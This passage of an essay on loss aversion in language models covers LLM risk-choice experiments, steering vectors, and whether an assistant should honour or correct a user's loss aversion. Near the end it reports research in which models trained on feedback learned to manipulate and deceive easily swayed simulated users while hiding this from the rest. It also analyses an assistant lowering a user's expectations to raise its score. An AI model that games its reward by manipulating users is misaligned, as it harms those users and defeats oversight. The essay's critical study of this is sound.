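Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower, so loss aversion was not the main reason for their choices. When the two were equal, most models usually took the sure amount. Expected value doesn't predict which option a model will choose in a tie, but prospect theory can represent a preference for the sure one.

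A λ barely above 1 is enough to do this for bets that could win or lose money. Suppose a model values money in proportion to its amount and rejects a coin flip only when the possible win is no larger than the possible loss. The closest favourable bet that Marks and Vollberg could offer wins 10 pounds or loses 9, so any λ between 1 and about 1.11 predicts the same choices. Their estimates for GPT-5 nano, which they studied in more detail, ran from 1.005 to 1.04. A model with a λ in that range would accept the coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. The estimates for Kimi K2.5 ran from 1.07 to 1.28, so it might accept or refuse.

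Ge and colleagues could not estimate λ reliably because none of their gambles mixed gains and losses. Instead, they fitted one β, the measure of how reliably a chooser picks the better option, for gains and another for losses, and used the ratio as a stand-in for loss aversion. For people, β was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The participants probably divided almost evenly on the questions about losses, but if the ratio is read as loss aversion, it implies that people hardly mind losing money.

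The curvature estimates from the three pairs are just as uncertain. With the fitted probability weights included, the parameters for GPT-5.1 and those for Olmo-3-32B-Think both predict exactly the choices of an expected-value maximiser, even though the exponents alone suggest that GPT-5.1 (0.87) is cautious and Olmo-3-32B-Think (1.33) is bold. For the human participants, the exponent was 0.87 in one version of prospect theory and 0.04 in another that fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise.

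The fitted β depends partly on the model's temperature, a setting that developers and researchers can adjust to control how random its answers are. If the answer is a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the fitted β without changing how the model ranks the options.

### Ratings that disagree with choices

The feeling ratings in the fifth account came from a separate task, in which Marks and Vollberg asked each model to rate how happy or unhappy it would be to win or lose between 0.20 and 12 pounds, on a scale from −50 to 50. They treat the ratings as self-reports, not as evidence that models feel anything.

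When each question came in a separate prompt, the ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened. GPT-5 nano's fitted ratings were about 21 for a win of 20 pence and about 40 for a win of 12 pounds. When it rated all the amounts in one list, the fitted ratings were 0.3 and 18, almost in proportion to the money. In separate prompts, eight of the nine models gave more intense ratings to gains than to equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This asymmetry usually weakened or disappeared when other amounts were also shown. The results were similar when the amounts were changes in a share price.

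Depending on the prompt, a developer who built a value function from these answers would get either a curve that favours gains or a nearly straight line. Neither would reliably improve predictions of the model's choices, since the account based on feelings did not consistently outperform the others. Part of the disagreement between ratings and choices may arise because the ratings were made in isolation, whereas choices always involve at least two options.

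### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped one model's preferences without assuming a formula for them. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct repeatedly chose between two gambles, each with its own probabilities of paying $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a random new gamble replaced the rejected one. Gambles the model preferred stayed longer, so the researchers could use 3,000 choices to estimate how strongly it preferred gambles in each range of probabilities.

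Under expected utility, gambles that are equally good lie on straight parallel lines in such a map, while under prospect theory the lines bend and fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither. Zhu and colleagues judged this by eye, and they drew prospect theory with only one set of parameters, so a different set might fit better. The gambles also involved no losses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model must follow one of the two theories because people roughly follow one of them.

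They then looked for a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that matched these preferences. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's activity as it ran made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built from lists of words about danger and safety had little effect on Gemma's choices.

The successful vector also changed how risky Gemma rated activities unrelated to gambling, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The model described stealing a cable television connection as a "slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts when the vector was added, and as "not ethical" when it was subtracted. A developer who wanted only bolder investment advice might therefore also get a more lenient view of theft.

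Prompts can also change how much risk a model takes. Hartley and colleagues told GPT-4o to adopt personality traits at different strengths. Openness to experience had the largest effect on the risks it took, as in studies of people. The older GPT-4 Turbo showed no consistent pattern.

Liu, Yang and Tam instead trained a model with DPO on pairs of statements, one that matched an investor's attitude to risk and one that did not. They report that the model's choices then suited its investors better. But a model had labelled those attitudes, and it had classed nearly all women as cautious. The training therefore rewards agreement with the labels, whether or not they fit a particular client.

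### Textbook problems and longer tasks

The models may have seen the test problems in training. Zhu and colleagues tested their steering on the choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars and a certain 3,000, which is among the best-known examples in prospect theory, and they used it unchanged. Hartley and colleagues warn that models have probably memorised popular psychological tests. Ge and colleagues altered the numbers in classic problems to reduce this risk. This makes published answers harder to recall, but a model could still recognise the type of problem and apply the textbook rule.

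The models also had nothing to gain or lose in these tests. Marks and Vollberg point out that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Such an agent has to find its own options and estimate the odds. It acts on a customer's instructions, and these could change its attitude to risk as much as "Joseph" and "Kelly" changed Qwen's.

A language model that makes many decisions in a row would choose differently depending on whether it counts each loss separately or only the running total of gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg came closest to testing this when they let two models see their earlier questions and answers. But that history included no winnings or losses, so the models had no running total to consider.

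## Whether an aligned agent should honour loss aversion or correct it

An AI assistant that invests for a loss-averse person can either correct for her loss aversion or choose as she would. Economists faced this question before AI developers did, because doctors and governments also make decisions for people whose choices violate expected utility.

### Removing the bias

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes measuring a person's utilities with prospect theory and then making decisions for her with expected utility. This can change the utility a doctor infers from a patient's answer. Suppose the doctor asks a patient with a chronic illness what chance of success she would need to accept an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and she answers 90%. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has 0, her present life has a utility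 of 0.90 under expected utility.

Prospect theory gives a different figure. With her present health as the reference point, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u, where u is the utility of her present life. At the chance of success p that she names, the two balance:

$$w^+(p)\,(1-u)=\lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,u$$

With the 1992 medians, the 90% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.71, the 10% chance of death has a weight of 0.17, and u is 0.65. A doctor who maximised expected utility with this corrected figure would recommend an operation with a 30% chance of killing the patient, although she said she would accept no more than 10%.

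The evidence for the correction comes from comparing two ways of measuring utility. One is to ask people for a probability, as the doctor did, and the other is to ask for a sure outcome that they consider as good as a gamble. The two should agree under expected utility, but they differ systematically. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the differences. The corrected utilities are therefore more consistent, but they could still leave out something the patient cares about.

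They recommended the correction only where nobody can discuss the biases with the person directly. They also meant to remove only the loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes in how a choice is described. If someone has good reasons to give losses more weight than gains, they counted that as part of her utility. But λ, when estimated from choices, includes both kinds of loss aversion.

Thoma (2023) points out in *Merely Means Paternalist* that correcting loss aversion does not remove every effect of the reference point. Suppose an assistant drops the loss-aversion coefficient λ and the probability weights but keeps the value function's exponent of 0.88. It accepts a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. But it still takes the sure option in one of a pair of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems and gambles in the other, although the final outcomes are the same in both.

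### Is there an unbiased chooser to serve?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to reconstructing what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. Suppose the woman who refuses the coin flip had unlimited attention and perfect arithmetic. She would know that the flip is worth 5 dollars on average, but she might still refuse it, because better reasoning wouldn't necessarily stop her minding losses.

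*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the project of correcting preferences by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A corrected preference can then be one that fits with the rest of her attitudes, which answers the psychological objection that there is no inner rational agent to discover. But attitudes can usually be made to fit in several ways. If she takes the sure option when the outcomes are described as gains and gambles when the same outcomes are described as losses, coherence requires one of the choices to change but doesn't settle which.

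*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* derives an impossibility result from four axioms. When a person's choices change with the context, an adviser can hold either that context makes no difference to what is good for her or that her own choices determine what is good for her, but not both.

Thoma's criticism is more damaging because she grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people correctly. She argues that two people can make identical choices, and so have the same loss-aversion coefficient λ, when one cares only about money and the other also cares about the chance of avoiding any loss. Correcting for λ might help the first person, but it would override something the second one values. Her example challenges the defence that the correction respects a person's ends and improves only the means.

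Thoma also imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has had. Offered either 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100 or none, he takes the 47. His cousin, who also values every cookie equally, takes the gamble. Thoma considers neither irrational. Both can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his utility function has to be curved and his cousin's straight, so his reflects caution as well as how much he likes cookies. An assistant that measured only how much he likes cookies and chose the option with the highest average value would impose his cousin's attitude to risk on him.

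Some evidence suggests that the utilities in prospect theory measure how much people value outcomes. Thoma cites research in which these utilities matched people's judgements of riskless outcomes, though the best known of these studies used only simple gambles over gains. But even a perfect match would not answer her point that the Cookie Monster knows what cookies are worth to him and still prefers to be careful.

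Thoma would instead find the expected-utility model closest to the person's actual choices, to override as few of them as possible. This keeps more of her caution, but Rabin's argument shows that the fit can't be perfect. If the woman refuses the coin flip at every level of wealth, any utility curve over wealth that reproduces her refusals also implies refusing some very attractive large bets. The closest model would therefore mispredict some of her choices about small bets or some about large ones. An assistant could avoid this by using gains and losses as outcomes, but then it would be honouring her reference point after all.

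### Caution without a reference point

The philosopher Lara Buchak gave the most developed defence of such caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Under her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble that pays a good outcome y with probability p and a bad outcome x otherwise is worth

$$u(x)+r(p)\,\big(u(y)-u(x)\big)$$

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the person gives more weight to worse outcomes. Buchak regards this as a strategy for getting what one wants, not a misjudgement of the odds. Someone may reasonably prefer securing a moderate outcome to making an excellent one possible.

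A little caution is enough to make someone refuse the coin flip. The Cookie Monster is indifferent between the gamble and 45 cookies, which gives r(0.5) = 0.45. Someone with the same r who values every dollar equally would value the flip at −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5 dollars and turn it down. If r(p) is p^1.15, which is also about 0.45 at p = 0.5, she would value 100 flips taken together at about 370 dollars and accept them.

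Buchak's theory justifies less of human behaviour than it first appears to, because its formula has no reference point. Under the formula, a person who values every dollar equally refuses the single flip whether she is 500 dollars ahead or 500 behind. She also gives the same answer when someone redescribes gains as losses. The theory therefore supports an assistant that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but not one that copies λ along with a moving reference point.

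A more direct reason to honour loss aversion is that losses hurt. If losing 100 dollars makes someone more miserable than winning 110 makes her happy, an assistant that ignores this leaves out part of the outcome. But choices reflect how people expect to feel, and those expectations can be wrong. In 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues found that people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses affected them less than they had predicted. The stakes were small, so the study is weak evidence about larger losses, such as losing a house, but it does suggest that an assistant should not treat λ as a measure of pain.

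In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that the right policy depends on the assistant's role. In their example, a financial adviser secretly risks a cautious client's retirement savings and happens to win. If the client's caution was only a way to get money, she has lost nothing she values, but if she also cares about not having such risks taken with her savings, the adviser has deprived her of something despite winning.

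Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI systems that represent a user from tools that produce a result for her. A system that sends messages and arranges meetings in her name should copy her attitude to risk, because other people will take its actions as hers. The developer of a tool may have reason to set or limit its attitude to risk. An autonomous car should not drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner would. For cases where nobody knows the person's attitude, they cite Buchak's view that whoever decides for her should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

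An assistant that faithfully represents a user still has to decide which of her attitudes to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider an investor who prefers the safe option in each decision but also worries about having too little money at retirement. Years of safe choices are likely to leave her with less, so an assistant that defers to her caution about each investment fails to respect her caution about the final sum. The same problem arises if it refuses 100 favourable coin flips one at a time.

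### Choices that depend on wording

The arguments for honouring loss aversion mostly do not extend to framing effects. A person can say why she minds losing 100 dollars, but few people would defend accepting a payment described one way and rejecting it when described another way. It is also unclear how an assistant would honour such choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. An assistant would influence a user's answer whichever wording it used, so it could not simply defer to her.

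Some philosophers defend a few of these choices. José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Frame It Again* (2020) that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions when each draws attention to a different reason. His examples are hard conflicts, such as Agamemnon's choice in Greek legend between saving his daughter and leading his fleet to war. Thoma similarly warns that ruling out values that depend on the frame restricts what people may care about. These points are fair, but they apply only to descriptions that give someone a reason, and calling 450 dollars "50 dollars short of 500" usually does not.

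An assistant can often handle framing effects by showing the user both descriptions and asking again, without deciding which choice was the mistake. If she still gives different answers, neither is a settled preference, and for a large or irreversible decision the assistant could leave things as they are until she has thought about it.

### Money pumps

Inconsistent choices can also cost an agent money, which is the traditional argument for making an artificial agent obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For example, framing can lead someone to pay for trades that leave her where she started. A woman holds an option that will make her 1,500 pounds richer for certain. The alternative is a gamble that will make her either 1,000 or 2,000 pounds richer, with equal chances. A dealer describes her sure option as a certain loss of 500 from 2,000, and she pays 50 pounds to swap it for the gamble.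 He then describes the gamble as an even chance of gaining 1,000 on top of 1,000, and she pays another 50 to swap back. With the 1992 median parameters she accepts both trades, so she holds the sure option again but is 100 pounds poorer. The dealer can repeat this for as long as she accepts his descriptions.

Probability weighting allows a money pump even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a person owns a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, which pays 3,000 dollars.

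1. A dealer offers, for 10 dollars, to change the second-round prize to an 80% chance of 4,000. Overall this is a 20% chance of 4,000, which cumulative prospect theory ranks above a 25% chance of 3,000. She pays.
2. If she reaches the second round, she holds an 80% chance of 4,000. She now prefers 3,000 for certain, and pays another 10 dollars to change back.

She ends up 10 or 20 dollars worse off than if she had kept the original ticket, whatever happens in the draw.

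One reply is that she could look ahead. If she knows she will change back in the second round, she can refuse the first trade and pay nothing. Another, which the philosopher Edward McClennen argued for in 1990, is that she could make a plan and keep to it. She would pay for the first trade, refuse the second and keep the 20% chance she preferred at the start. Although looking ahead means giving up the gamble she wanted, and keeping to the plan means turning down something she prefers when the time comes, neither lets the dealer exploit her.

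Defenders of expected utility also have arguments that do not involve a dealer. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* shows that an agent meets four premises about behaviour exactly when it maximises expected utility at every choice point. Someone who keeps to a plan she would not choose afresh has to reject one of the premises, and can reasonably do so if she thinks her earlier decisions matter.

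Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid exploitation even if its preferences are not consistent across every situation. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not form a single utility function. This seems right for an assistant with a limited job. An agent that trades online all day is at greater risk of exploitation, because other programs may search for these inconsistencies.

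Money pumps give little reason to remove loss aversion itself. An agent that measures gains and losses from a fixed reference point, with λ at 2.25 and no probability weighting, satisfies all four axioms. If its reference point is instead whatever it now owns, loss aversion tends to make it reluctant to trade, like the students who would not part with their mugs. It misses opportunities as a result, but a dealer who wants it to trade in circles has to overcome that reluctance at each trade.

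### Lowering expectations

A reference point creates a different danger when the assistant can move it. Suppose a developer scores an assistant by comparing its results with what the user expected, weighting shortfalls 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If the user expects 120 dollars and the assistant earns her 100, the score is −2.25 × 20 = −45. If the assistant first persuades her to expect only 80, the same 100 dollars scores +20. To score +20 without lowering her expectation, it would have to earn her 140 dollars.

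The reference point creates this incentive, and loss aversion strengthens it. With λ at 1, the change in expectation would raise the score by 40 points instead of 65. A simple utility function that scored only the 100 dollars would give the assistant no reason to discourage her. The richer function may describe her satisfaction better but still be a worse goal, because the assistant can raise the score by lowering her expectations without helping her.

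Adding the money to the score, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model does, would not remove the problem, because the score would still rise by 65, from 55 to 120 instead of from −45 to +20. In their model, whether a person should take the coin flip can also depend on what she expects, so an assistant could make taking the flip the right choice by announcing in advance that it would take it.

A developer could fix the reference point at whatever the user expected before the assistant spoke to her. This would remove the reward for misleading her, because the score would be −45 whatever the assistant told her. But it would also give the assistant no credit for correcting a mistaken expectation. If she expects 120 because she has misread a contract, the assistant should tell her so, and she may be less disappointed as a result. The developer could reward only truthful corrections, but would need a way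 to check them, and the assistant could still choose which truths to mention.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models the general problem of people whose reward functions change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. It shows that standard training methods can reward the system for changing people in ways they would not want. Training the system only on immediate results helps in some cases. For example, an assistant trained this way gains nothing by lowering someone's expectations today to get a higher score tomorrow. But it is also worse at anything that requires accepting worse results now for better ones later.

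"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, such as serving the preferences a person has now or those she will have later. Each definition either allows influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be useful. In the example above, judging the assistant by the user's original expectation is safe but can punish the assistant for a loss it did not cause. Judging it by her final expectation rewards it for making her pessimistic.

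Later experiments suggest that language models can learn to influence people in this way. In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well towards the rest, which would make the problem hard to find by sampling conversations. The study shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies when they increase reward, but it used simulated users and did not test loss aversion, so it does not show that a model would learn to lower expectations.

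### Assuming less about people

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to build any theory of human choice into an assistant. Some argue that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, so a developer might accept expected utility theory as an idealisation even though people fall short of it. Nobody makes a similar argument for prospect theory, so the case for using it depends on how accurately it describes people. Sceptics think it is not accurate enough to serve as a foundation. They would rather learn people's preferences, inconsistencies included, and assume only that people can answer questions, perhaps differently each time.

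An assistant still has to decide which inconsistencies matter. A woman's feelings about her sister may change from week to week, while she wants coffee every morning. An assistant that trusted the steadier preference would put coffee ahead of her sister. To avoid this mistake, it needs a theory of human choice that distinguishes changes of mind that reflect what she cares about from those that are noise. Shah and colleagues' simulations support this, since the network given no help in separating values from errors earned almost none of the available reward.

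In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that assumes fairly little. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. An assistant following this rule could accept a coin flip that wins 1,000 dollars or loses 1 if its user always does. If she sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100, the assistant could not rank accepting against refusing and would have to ask her.

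The rule is safe, but it often leaves options unranked because one careless choice can remove a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let analysts discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. This makes the rule more useful but again requires a judgement about what counts as a mistake. The method still requires less than a full theory, since an analyst can recognise that someone misread a payoff table without knowing her λ.

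### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind most of this debate, that an assistant is aligned when it satisfies its user's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences vary over time and between contexts. On this view, a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A research brief from IEAI (2026), a Munich institute for AI ethics, likewise notes that some preferences reflect what people need better than others do.

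They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that bar associations set rules for how lawyers may act for clients, while personal assistants mostly agree their duties with the person they work for. A doctor need not order every test an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser may decline to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency.

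This approach handles manipulation better than the others. An adviser who talks down a client's expectations to make his own results look good has broken a duty of honesty, even if she ends up more satisfied. We can judge this without deciding which of her expectations was the right reference point. The same standard would forbid an assistant from choosing its wording to get a particular answer.

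A standard of conduct for the assistant is less helpful in deciding whether to honour or correct loss aversion, because people who agree that an assistant should be honest and competent may still disagree about whether it should take a favourable bet for someone who hates losing. Whoever writes the standard would have to settle that disagreement or let each user decide for herself. For instance, the standard could require the assistant to explain once that refusing 100 bets that each gain 5 dollars on average means giving up 500 dollars on average, ask whether she wants it to judge the bets one by one or together, and then follow her answer.
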